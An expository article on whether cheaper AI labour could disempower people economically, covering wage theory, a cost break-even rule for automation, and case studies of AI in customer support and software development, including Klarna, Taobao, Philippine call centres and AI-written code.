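# Displacement of human labour by cheaper AI as a route to human disempowerment

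## What the argument claims and the economics it uses

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence, human disempowerment means that people in general lose the ability to steer what happens to them, including the ability to command resources, influence governments and, in the worst case, feed themselves. In the labour-displacement account, AI systems become able to do people's work for less money, and employers buy the cheaper service. Most adults get their income from wages, and according to the argument, wages are also a large part of why companies and governments have to take notice of them. Disempowerment could therefore happen without an AI system seizing power or a person using one to do so, as many other accounts involve. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the idea at length, but treats the economy as only one of several systems that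 could drift away from human interests in this way.

### The chain of claims

Written out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. AI systems come to do some task as well as the people who now do it for pay.
2. Using AI for the task comes to cost less than paying those people.
3. Competition makes firms switch, since a firm that keeps the dearer method loses customers to one that does not.
4. The people who lose the work do not find other work that is equally good.
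5. Over enough tasks, this shrinks the income that humans get from labour.
6. Human influence over companies and governments shrinks with that income.

Capable, cheap AI does not harm anyone by itself. When employers switch to it, people lose their jobs, or at least some of the tasks in them. Workers who can't find equally good work end up with lower wages, or with lasting unemployment if they find nothing. As labour income shrinks, labour receives a smaller share of national income. People lose political influence only at the last step of the argument.

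These outcomes can occur separately, and jobs and wages can even move in opposite directions. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two American occupations that computers changed over four decades. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their numbers grew by 175%. Software had taken over the simple parts of the accounting clerks' work, and fewer people were qualified to do the hard parts that remained. It had taken over the hard parts of the inventory clerks' work, and almost anyone could do the rest. Similarly, in a model from *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), AI of average human competence lowers specialists' wages from 4.15 to 2.90, in the model's units, without reducing employment.

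Wages can also rise while the labour share falls. The labour share is all the pay for work divided by national income, and the rest goes to the owners of capital, land and compute (the computing capacity that AI systems use). In the United States it has stayed near 60% for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Suppose output doubles while total pay rises by half. Workers as a group earn more, but their share drops from 60% to 45%. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives the same pattern, with wages rising more slowly than output, from a model in which AI replaces labour fairly easily but not too easily.

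"Labour income shrinks" can therefore mean that labour's share of total income falls or that wages themselves fall, and the two meanings support different conclusions. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence while staying well off, from absolute disempowerment, in which they also struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment requires only that labour's share falls and that people's influence falls with it. Absolute disempowerment requires that wages and whatever else people live on, such as dividends or state benefits, together fall below the cost of living. Showing that wages will keep rising would therefore answer the argument for absolute disempowerment but not the argument for relative disempowerment. Anyone who expects labour's share to fall still has to show that people who vote, or who own the machines, would lose influence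 as a result. Autor and Thompson fear that they would, and that a steep fall in the labour share could cause democracies to fail even while plenty of human work remained.

### How a wage comes about

If a window-cleaning firm with two vans and four cleaners could take on another $180 of work a day by hiring a fifth cleaner, that $180 is the fifth cleaner's marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of an input. The firm gains by hiring at any daily wage below $180. In a competitive market, other firms make similar calculations and bid for the same workers, so pay tends towards the marginal product. An employer with few rivals can pay less. Because the firm has only two vans, a sixth cleaner would add less than the fifth.

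How much a worker adds thus depends on what else the firm has. A third van raises the cleaners' marginal product because vans and cleaners are complements, inputs that firms use together. A machine that washes windows unaided is a substitute for the cleaners, and it lowers their marginal product because the firm can now get the same clean windows without them. The machine may also be a complement to the colleague who sells the contracts, who now has a cheaper service to offer.

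In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) uses marginal product to explain why pay was so low for most of history. In the Malthusian age, land was the scarce input. Each extra worker on the same fields added less food, and the population grew until the marginal product of labour had fallen to subsistence level. Industrial technology then advanced much faster than the workforce grew. Labour became the scarce input, and its marginal product rose along with output, which grew roughly twentyfold. On this account, wages are high because labour is scarce, and a technology that ends that scarcity could lower them.

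A common reply appeals to comparative advantage, which belongs to whoever gives up least by doing a task, even if someone else does it better. In *What Will Remain for People to Do*, the economist Daniel Susskind asks readers to imagine that the footballer Lionel Messi is secretly also the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still leave the knitting to a slower knitter, because an hour of it would cost him an hour of a footballer's income, while the slower knitter gives up almost nothing. By the same logic, people could have something useful to do even if machines were better at everything. However, the example does not show what the knitter earns. Noah Smith bases his hopes on comparative advantage in his essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, and Korinek answers that trade can stay worthwhile even as its terms keep getting worse for workers.

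A wage may not fall as far as the worker's marginal product does. The law may set a minimum wage. A worker may also refuse any offer below her reservation wage, the lowest pay she will accept given what another job, a benefit or time at home is worth to her. Without some other income, nobody can work for long for less than the subsistence wage, which just covers what a person needs to live.

Economists call all of these wage floors, but they protect workers less than the term suggests. A legal minimum supports the pay of people who have jobs but gives employers no reason to hire. A worker's reservation wage depends on her alternatives, so it falls if AI lowers the pay in other jobs she could take. Nor does anything oblige employers to pay a subsistence wage. Wages settled at that level in Korinek's Malthusian economy because hunger and death limited the number of workers.

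### When a firm switches

A machine that can do a job may still stand idle. There are robots that fold laundry more productively than people, Susskind points out, and households and hotels go on employing cleaners because the robots cost so much more. For any one task, a firm switches to AI when

D/Q + m + r·w < w

The right side, w, is the labour cost of having a person do the task once. The left side is the cost of doing it with AI. D is the one-off development cost of training the model and fitting it into the workplace, and Q is the number of tasks the system will do, so D/Q is the development cost per task. The running cost, m, is what one more task costs once the system exists, mostly for compute, and r is the share of human time that checking still takes. If r is zero, AI does the whole task, which is full substitution. Any higher value is partial automation.

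The rule combines parts of two recent models. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) spreads a fixed development cost over the number of times an organisation deploys the system. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compares the wage with the price of compute plus the human time spent on review and correction.

In a hypothetical example, a person costs $5 per task (w). An AI system costs $200,000 to develop (D) and 50 cents per task to run (m), and checking its work takes a fifth of the time the task used to take (r). Over 100,000 tasks, the AI route costs $3.50 per task, made up of $2 for development, 50 cents for running and $1 for checking, so the firm switches. Over 40,000 tasks, development alone costs $5 per task, so the firm stays with people. The break-even volume is D / ((1 − r)w − m), which is about 57,000 tasks here.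 If checking takes half the original time, it rises to 100,000. If checking takes nine tenths, the firm saves 50 cents of labour per task but spends the same amount running the system, so it never recovers the development cost at any volume.

Banerjee and colleagues also include the costs of unreliable output, rule breaches and reputational damage for AI, and the costs of errors, absence and staff turnover for human workers. An AI system with a lower price can cost more than human labour once these are counted.

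Because w appears on both sides of the inequality, workers can affect the firm's choice by accepting lower pay. In the example with 100,000 tasks and light checking, people keep the work if they accept anything under about $3.12 a task. The technology then lowers their pay without eliminating their jobs. If a minimum wage prevents this, or if the workers have better options, the technology replaces them and the going wage stays the same. Once the firm has spent its $200,000, it can't recover the money by using people instead, so they have to compete with the running cost alone. To do that, they would have to accept about 62 cents a task.

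### Why earlier machines did not end work

The break-even rule covers one task in one firm and doesn't address what the displaced worker does next. Past experience gives grounds for optimism about that. Farming employed 41% of the American workforce in 1900 and 2% in 2000, yet total employment did not fall. The St. Louis Fed's *Examining the "Lump of Labor" Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020), a teaching essay from a regional bank of the US central bank, uses these figures to argue against the lump of labour fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that any work a machine takes on is lost to people. The belief dates back at least to 1589, when Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine because she feared it would put knitters out of work.

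Some of the new work comes from lower prices. When a machine makes something cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that the industry ends up hiring. This is one form of the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that greater efficiency can raise total demand. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has invoked the paradox for AI, while cautioning that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies did. Lower prices can also create work in other industries, when customers buy the same amount as before and spend the savings on other things, which somebody has to produce.

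New tasks have been the larger remedy for the displacement of labour. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that about six in ten American workers in 2018 had a job title that had appeared only after 1940. Much new employment also came from new firms. Companies that first hired staff in 1978 or later supplied 42% of payroll jobs by 1998, while employment in older companies shrank.

None of this compensated the workers who were displaced. Autor and Thompson observe that new expertise typically benefits different people from those whose skills have lost their value, and factory workers who lost out to automation rarely became programmers. In the Industrial Revolution, working-class living standards took five decades to begin rising. The premise that displaced workers find no equally good work was therefore often true of individuals. It was false of the workforce as a whole, and the disempowerment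 argument requires it to be true at that level.

Technology replaces people at some tasks and raises the demand for them at others. Susskind (2025), in *The Economics of Work and Technology*, argues that people who worried about automation in the past kept overlooking the second effect. But that effect helps workers only while people remain the better or cheaper choice for the tasks in demand, and Susskind (2026), in *A World Without Work*, argues that technological progress could weaken it. The trade magazine HRM quotes his example of satellite navigation, which makes human drivers better today and will later make driverless cars more efficient. Susskind accepts that the amount of work grows, but he calls it the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy" to infer that people must do that work.

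Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do every kind of paid work that humans do, including physical work through machines, would make that possibility the normal case. Korinek writes output in the industrial economy as Y = A·F(K, L), where A is technology, K capital and L labour. With AGI it becomes Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M stands for AI compute and robots. Because M is added to L, machines can do the work of labour, so firms can relieve a labour shortage by building more machines, and wages fall as the machines' value falls. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, likewise finds that wages converge to the cost of the compute that could reproduce the work. Short of AGI, labour's share of income still depends a good deal on whether new tasks for people appear. In the simulations of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), that share settles at about 40% if none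 appear and at about 60% if they keep pace with automation.

Autor and Thompson warn against a "lump of expertise" fallacy, the idea that people will run out of new things to become expert in. They are right that nobody in 1900 could have listed today's jobs, but people got those jobs because the machines of the time could not do them. This history is therefore good evidence that people will find new work while AI still has gaps in what it can do, but much weaker evidence that they will after AGI.

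The break-even rule implies that new tasks have some protection from automation. A new kind of work starts small, so Q is low, and a firm that would have to develop a system specially for it does better to hire someone. This protection lasts as long as development stays expensive. If an AI system can learn unfamiliar work as readily as a new recruit, D is close to zero for each new task. Korinek expects that, even in a trade as small as restoring antique clocks, teaching the craft to a machine will probably be quicker than teaching it to another person.

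## Customer support, where AI takes over part of an office job

Customer support agents help people with orders, refunds, passwords and faulty software. Their employers already hold records of past conversations, which developers can use to train an AI system. They also handle a large number of contacts. Ni, Wang and colleagues report in *Generative AI in Action* (2026) that Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba, receives about 400,000 requests a day for chats about returns, refunds and similar problems. With so many contacts, the development cost per contact can be tiny. Under the break-even rule, the decision to switch then depends mostly on the running cost and on how much human time the work still takes.

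A company can introduce AI gradually. AI can suggest replies to human agents, handle simple requests alone, or handle most contacts and pass on the hard ones. Taobao combines these methods. Its customers start with a chatbot, and if it can't help, they may go on to a human agent, who gets suggested replies from another AI system.

### AI that suggests replies

The best-known evidence on AI assistance comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses for a large software company. From late 2020 the company gave some of these agents an assistant that followed each chat and proposed replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Trainers could take only a few agents at a time, so members of the same team got access in different months.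 The researchers could therefore compare agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it.

Access to the AI assistant raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15%, from an average of about two. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not become significantly more productive and resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats. New agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. The developers gave extra weight to top performers' chats when training the system, which probably helped it pass on those agents' methods to others.

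This early result comes from an old model, GPT-3, and managers chose who got access first rather than assigning it at random. In early 2024, Alibaba ran a randomised experiment with 5,940 Taobao agents, all in their first year. Ni and colleagues found that agents with access to AI suggestions identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster, but their chats overall were only 1.1% shorter. Agents used the suggestions in about a fifth of their chats. Ratings rose sharply for the weakest agents and fell for the strongest, who began spending more time in other chats and kept customers waiting.

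Newer tools can save far more time. An adviser at the cosmetics company L'Oréal used to spend 10 minutes clicking through about 15 screens to issue a discount code, and now types a request. According to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), the company's AI tools cut the time advisers spend on a case by 64%.

Whether such savings eliminate jobs depends on how much work comes in. If agents resolve 15% more issues an hour, the same number of issues takes 13% fewer hours, and a company needs 15% more issues to keep everyone occupied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year, so a company that stopped hiring could lose more than half its agents in a year without firing anyone.

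The effect on pay is less certain because the researchers had no wage data. An AI assistant that helps weak agents much more than strong ones makes experience less valuable to an employer. Pay could therefore fall even if the number of jobs grew, as happened to Autor and Thompson's inventory clerks. But an assistant can make the job more bearable. Customers were more polite to agents who had one, and fewer of the newer agents quit.

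### AI that answers customers alone

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, went much further in early 2024 and had an AI assistant answer customers directly. After one month, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The company also reported that customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, repeat inquiries had dropped by 25%, and customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

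Those numbers imply that the assistant was mostly doing easy work. Each of the 700 agents would have had to handle about 3,300 conversations a month, or about 20 an hour in a 160-hour month. The agents in the American software study handled about 2.4 an hour. Twenty an hour is plausible for brief questions about a payment or a delivery, especially if agents handle several chats at once, but not for problems that take a long time to diagnose.

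Klarna paused hiring for more than a year while it developed its AI. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, announced that it was recruiting people again (Ivanova, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, 2025). He said that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality", and he wanted customers always to be able to reach a human, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. The company was trying out remote staff who log in when they want to work, and hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents it still used through outsourcing firms.

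Klarna gave up the hiring freeze but kept the assistant, though many people took this for a retreat from AI. Siemiatkowski soon clarified his remarks, as March (2025) describes in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. According to the trade publication CX Dive (2025), Klarna told investors that by November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. The assistant took on more work while Klarna looked for people to do the rest of it better.

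It is harder to tell how many people lost work. City AM's *Klarna swings back to profit after delivering second $1bn quarter* reports that Klarna's total headcount has halved since the start of 2022. But that period begins two years before the assistant's launch, and the count covers all kinds of employees. It would not normally include agents who work for an outsourcing firm. The figure of 853 agents measures work done rather than the number of people dismissed.

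Salesforce, an American company that sells customer-management software, offers even weaker evidence. It cut 133 jobs in August 2026, its third round of cuts that year. *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round* (Stan, 2026) reports that the official filings did not cite AI, but that the chief executive, Marc Benioff, credited it anyway. Benioff has a commercial reason to present job cuts as proof that AI works, because Salesforce sells AI agents under the name Agentforce. An earlier round affected even the Agentforce team, according to *Salesforce lays off more employees in new round of cuts* (Sunil, 2026). Neither report gives a figure for support agents replaced by AI.

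In June 2026 Salesforce agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, formerly Intercom, whose AI agent resolves complex queries from start to finish by chat, email or phone (Salesforce, 2026). Fin trained its own model for customer support and sells the service to many businesses. A small shop could not afford to develop such a model, but it can pay to use one because the supplier spreads the development cost over all its clients. Being small therefore protects a company's support jobs less than the break-even rule would suggest if each company had to build its own system.

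When AI takes the simple requests, the remaining agents handle the angry customers, the unusual faults and the cases that need judgment. They need more skill than the average agent did before, and there are fewer of them per customer. This puts them closer to Autor and Thompson's accounting clerks, whose wages rose as their numbers fell. AI assistance and AI that answers alone could therefore push the remaining agents' pay in opposite directions, and a company that uses both may see little change in average pay.

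A job's tasks can change while its title stays the same. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) analysed 9.4 million American job advertisements from all occupations. From late 2023 the advertised work shifted away from tasks that AI can speed up. About half of the shift came from employers advertising different jobs, and about 40% from changes in the tasks within similar jobs.

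### What a resolved contact costs

Klarna's forecast gain of $40 million works out at about $1.45 per conversation, if the assistant kept up its first month's pace all year. Klarna also reports that its customer service cost per transaction fell from $0.32 in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025 (CX Dive, 2025). A transaction is a purchase, though, and most purchases presumably lead to no contact with support. This cost can fall because each contact gets cheaper or because fewer customers need help.

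For a company choosing between AI and people, the price of one AI conversation is only part of the cost. Let *a* be the cost of an AI attempt, *s* the share of contacts that AI resolves, *h* the cost of an average contact with a person, and *h′* the cost of a contact that a person takes over after AI has failed. Letting AI answer first is cheaper if

a + (1 − s)·h′ < h

Suppose an AI attempt costs 50 cents and succeeds 60% of the time. The hypothetical figures below compare a human agent who costs $4 per contact with one in a low-wage country who costs $1.

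| Arrangement | Agent costs $4 | Agent costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| People answer everything | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| AI first, and failed contacts cost the same as any other | $2.10 | $0.90 |
| AI first, and failed contacts take a person 25% longer | $2.50 | $1.00 |
| As above, and AI had resolved only the easy contacts | $4.00 | $1.38 |

Contacts that AI fails to resolve may take a person longer, because the customer has to explain the problem again or has lost patience. The last row also assumes that the contacts AI resolved would have cost half the average if a person had handled them, which means the others cost 1.75 times the average. AI then resolves 60% of contacts but removes only an eighth of the human work, and paying for the AI uses up the saving. A company that estimates its saving by multiplying the share of contacts resolved by the average cost of a contact will expect to save far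 more than it does.

Some customers whom AI seems to have helped come back. If one in six of them returned and needed an ordinary $4 conversation with a person, the average cost per contact would rise by another 40 cents.

Human agents also leave problems unresolved. The agents in the software study resolved 82% of their chats before they had AI help. On Taobao, customers came back about the same issue within three days after 38% of chats with human agents. If every further chat had the same chance of a repeat, resolving an issue would take 1.6 chats on average and, at $4 per chat, cost about $6.45. AI that produced fewer repeat contacts, as Klarna said its assistant did, could be worth using even if each conversation cost as much as one with a human agent.

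Customer ratings don't reliably show whether this has happened. In the Taobao experiment, AI suggestions improved ratings without reducing repeat contacts. Ni and colleagues note that the assistant gave agents no new solutions to offer and no authority to go beyond the platform's rules. An AI system that answers customers alone would be limited in the same way if its owner did not let it grant the refunds they ask for.

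AI assistance also makes human agents cheaper to employ. If a tool cut handling time by 64%, as one did at L'Oréal, the $4 contact would cost $1.44 plus the price of the tool. Letting AI answer first would then save 22 cents a contact instead of $1.50, assuming that agents take 25% longer on contacts the AI fails to resolve. Partial automation can therefore protect the remaining jobs from full substitution, at least for a while, although a company that needs only 36% of the old labour per contact may already have let many agents go.

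### Call centres in the Philippines and India

Companies moved much of their customer support to the Philippines and India because wages there are lower, so AI has to cost even less to compete on price. So far, employment in the Philippines has continued to grow. In *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*, Quiambao (2026) reports a trade association's count of 1.68 million workers in contact centres and related services, up about 60,000. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan cautions that hiring might have been stronger without automation, and that some companies may be cutting jobs even as the total grows.

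The industry's main association had planned for 2.5 million outsourcing jobs of all kinds by 2028, but in July 2026 it lowered that target to between 1.85 and 2.14 million, as Ammachchi (2026) reports in *The Philippine Paradox*. The bottom of that range is below the 1.9 million people who worked in the industry in 2025. Punongbayan considers the old target unrealistic, since reaching it would have taken growth of 9.6% a year, and sees the revision partly as a correction.

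Revenue is growing slightly faster than employment, which Ammachchi attributes largely to automation and to clients who pay for results instead of hours. In 2023 revenue grew by 9.2% and employment by 8.2%, while the forecasts for 2026 are 5.3% and 3.6%. Employment growth would thus slow by 4.6 percentage points and revenue growth by 3.9, so most of the slowdown in hiring accompanies slower revenue growth. AI could also contribute to that slower revenue growth. If an American company's chatbot settles a request before it reaches Manila, the Philippine firm loses revenue and has less reason to hire, even if it has automated none of its own work.

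Official job counts could also miss some lost work, because Philippine employers can put workers on "floating status", which suspends their work for up to six months without ending their employment. Former employees of the American outsourcing company TTEC say it suspended at least 1,500 people this way, but they blame the loss of a contract with the phone company Verizon, not AI. A bill in Congress and proposals from the US communications regulator also threaten these jobs, because they would discourage companies from using call centres abroad. Punongbayan thinks the prospect of these measures alone could lead clients to postpone expansion.

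Automation is starting to replace tasks that outsourcing workers used to do in India as well as the Philippines, according to CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026). The Philippine industry's strategy has shifted from adding staff to building AI skills and offering more specialised services, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026). But recruits have traditionally learned the job by handling simple requests. Punongbayan warns that if AI takes over those requests, the industry will demand experienced workers while weakening how it trains them, and wants employers to pay for apprenticeships. Weak hiring would hurt newcomers first, as US payroll data already show for young workers in jobs exposed to AI.

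AI could also move work to these countries. The assistant in the software study improved agents' English, especially outside the United States, and helped newcomers become productive within weeks. Both effects make an agent in Manila a better substitute for one in Ohio. AI could therefore cause an American agent to lose a job to someone who now does the work equally well for less pay, and the total number of people in customer support might not fall.

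## Software development, where AI writes most of the code at leading firms

Software developers have handed over more of their work to AI than customer support agents have. An AI agent given a description of a task can find the relevant files in a program, change them, run tests and submit the result for approval. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, three economists who studied AI's effects, call software "by far the most advanced application of generative AI to date". If capability alone were enough to displace people, developers should be among the first to lose their jobs.

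Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's filing for its planned public sale of shares. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. But writing code is only part of making a product. Claude leads about a quarter of the work of building Anthropic's next models and people lead the rest, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

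In April, Google said that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). In October, its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, said that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI therefore fully replaced human work in at most about 12% of changes and partly automated the rest. Other companies use AI less. In a survey cited by EconoTimes, technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

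### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence from inside a single company comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized firm that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. The study draws on records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and on logs of when and how much each developer used AI.

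The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not have caused all of this increase. Developers' output rose 46% after they started using AI, relative to that of colleagues whose use did not change in the same month. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026 and could reflect better models, automated review or changes unrelated to AI.

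Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first adopted AI tools, and by more as they used them more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while the lightest gained nothing, though more productive developers may simply have used AI more. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

The typical pull request nearly doubled in length, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained little of the gain. But a pull request is a step towards a product, and He and colleagues could not measure what the additional ones were worth to customers.

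### Where the gain is lost

The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The company let AI do much of the checking, which lowered r, the human checking time in the break-even rule. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. However, He and colleagues had no direct measure of defects or of how hard the code will be to maintain.

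In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the gain further, to finished software. They combined public records from GitHub, where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used AI tools. Their sample of over 100,000 developers covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

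With all three kinds of tool, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes). This is the 180% rise in coding activity that the study is known for. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases (numbered versions that users can install). Anthropic's 45-fold increase is in the quantity of code, where Demirer and colleagues found by far the largest gains.

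Some of the measured gain may come from people adopting tools when they are about to be busy. The researchers tested this by applying their method to Docker, a tool without AI, and found that commits rose by 23% in the long run. Even if that whole increase were bias, most of the 180% gain would remain. The 30% rise in releases is less certain because it is based on the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting AI.

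To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues model software as a series of stages, from lines of code through files, commits, pull requests and projects to releases. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with further effort, such as review or design. If output at one stage grows by a factor A while effort at the next stage stays the same, output there grows by

(θ·A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

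Here θ measures how much a stage depends on what it receives from the previous one, and σ measures how easily more of that input can make up for a lack of effort. The best fit to the autocomplete data has θ at 0.75 and σ at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for reviewing and assembling it. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. The formula predicts that this yields 1.54 times as many files and, four stages later, 1.09 times as many releases, close to the measured 1.10. Under the formula, even an infinite supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%.

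The model is highly simplified. It holds human effort at the later stages fixed, but developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time testing it. Newer agents also help with commits and pull requests, which is probably why they raised releases by more than autocomplete did. The limit therefore depends on which stages AI can take over. For an economy in which AI can do all work, it matters greatly whether some human checking will always remain.

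Software also needs users. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps did not collect more ratings in total, a measure of how much they were used. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have time to discover them.

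These losses protect developers' jobs. If AI lets each developer finish 30% more software, a company that wants the same amount as before needs 23% fewer developers. If the entire 180% gain reached the finished product, it would need 64% fewer.

### How cheaper software can keep developers employed

Companies may want more software as it gets cheaper, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. Whether this keeps developers employed depends on how much more software customers buy.

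Suppose a developer costs $10,000 a month and builds one feature a month, and competition keeps the price of a feature equal to its cost. AI then doubles each developer's output but adds $2,000 a month in compute costs per developer. Two features now cost $12,000, so the price of one falls to $6,000. The hypothetical figures below show what happens if customers respond strongly or weakly to the lower price.

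| Per month | Before AI | Strong demand | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a feature | $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Features sold | 100 | 260 | 140 |
| Developers employed | 100 | 130 | 70 |
| Customers' total spending | $1,000,000 | $1,560,000 | $840,000 |
| Share of spending that pays developers | 100% | 83% | 83% |

Customers have to buy 200 features, at a total cost of $1.2 million, to keep all 100 developers employed. If developers were the only cost, total spending would only need to stay at $1 million. Because a sixth of the money goes to compute, demand has to respond more strongly than the usual account of the paradox implies. Labour's share of spending falls to 83% even if employment rises by 30%.

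The example also assumes that firms pass lower costs on to customers. If a software firm with few rivals keeps charging $10,000, customers have no reason to buy more, and 50 developers can do the work of 100.

A surge in new consumer apps did not increase total app use, which suggests that demand is weak, but people have limited time for apps, and the data exclude software that companies buy or build for themselves. The company that He and colleagues studied found uses for far more code. Its total pull requests grew 3.1-fold and its output per developer 2.09-fold, so about 1.5 times as many people must have been contributing code by the end. Some of them may have been managers who had previously written little code, and one growing company can't represent the whole industry.

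*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Dario Amodei's version of the argument, in which AI does 90% of a job and people become ten times as productive by spending all their time on the remaining 10%. For everyone to keep their job, customers would have to want ten times as much output. A month later Amodei was more pessimistic, and suggested that significant, lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

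If AI fully substituted for human labour, customers could buy ten times as much software without creating any work for developers, and the extra money would go to the owners of AI systems and compute.

### Compute bills and salaries

AI could also fail to displace developers because it costs too much. In April 2026 several news stories claimed that AI had become more expensive than human workers. Most of them drew on Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026), which quoted Bryan Catanzaro, vice president of applied deep learning at the chip company Nvidia, as saying that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees".

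Others broadened the claim as they repeated it. Two days later, the headline of *‘The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported Catanzaro as saying that AI was "more expensive than paying human workers". He had spoken only about his own team and had given no figures. A deep-learning team probably needs a lot of compute for its experiments, whoever writes the code, so its compute bill is a poor guide to the cost of replacing an ordinary developer.

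Axios also reported that Uber's chief technology officer had already used up the company's AI budget for 2026. This shows that Uber underestimated its spending, but not that the AI cost more than its engineers. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It’d Cost Them* (Landymore, 2026) gives stronger examples. A software engineer in Stockholm said he probably spent more than his salary on Claude, and a few heavy users spent over $150,000 a month. Some were competing to use the most AI, and Fortune (2026) described a company that had encouraged this by ranking its teams on internal leaderboards.

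The company in the pull-request study had much smaller bills, although it set no limit on use. Its spending on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. That is less than 9% of the cost of a developer at $10,000 a month, as in the example above. If output rose only by the 46% that He and colleagues could link to each developer's own use of AI, the cost of a pull request would fall from about $470 to $350. The lower figure includes Claude Code but not other AI tools, which would add to it.

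AI suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, so the cost of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens used. If the price falls by 80% but an agent uses 50 times as many tokens, the task costs ten times as much. Fortune summed up the recent trend as "cheaper tokens, bigger bills". At the company above, spending per pull request rose more than tenfold in nine months, though the researchers could not separate the effect of prices from that of heavier use.

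AI costs very little to use for short tasks. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave AI models sums, puzzles and other exercises that economists use in experiments. The most accurate models cost less than 25 cents for 20 attempts, whereas a person in an online experiment might earn 25 cents for one correct answer. A coding agent costs more because it reads many files, runs tests and tries again when they fail, but it can also do much more valuable work. Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers say they can now do in minutes what used to take a day. A developer who costs $10,000 a month costs about $500 a day, so an agent that saved that day by using $50 worth of tokens would cost a tenth as much.

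A company with a large compute bill wouldn't necessarily save money by going back to people alone, just as an airline can spend more on fuel than on pilots without wanting to fly less. According to Landymore, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, proposed giving engineers tokens worth about half their base salary, which makes sense only if the tokens make them more productive. Engineers would then receive about two thirds of the combined spending on salaries and tokens, and AI suppliers the other third. Labour's share of the cost of software can thus fall before any developer loses a job or takes a pay cut.

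### Developer jobs in late 2026

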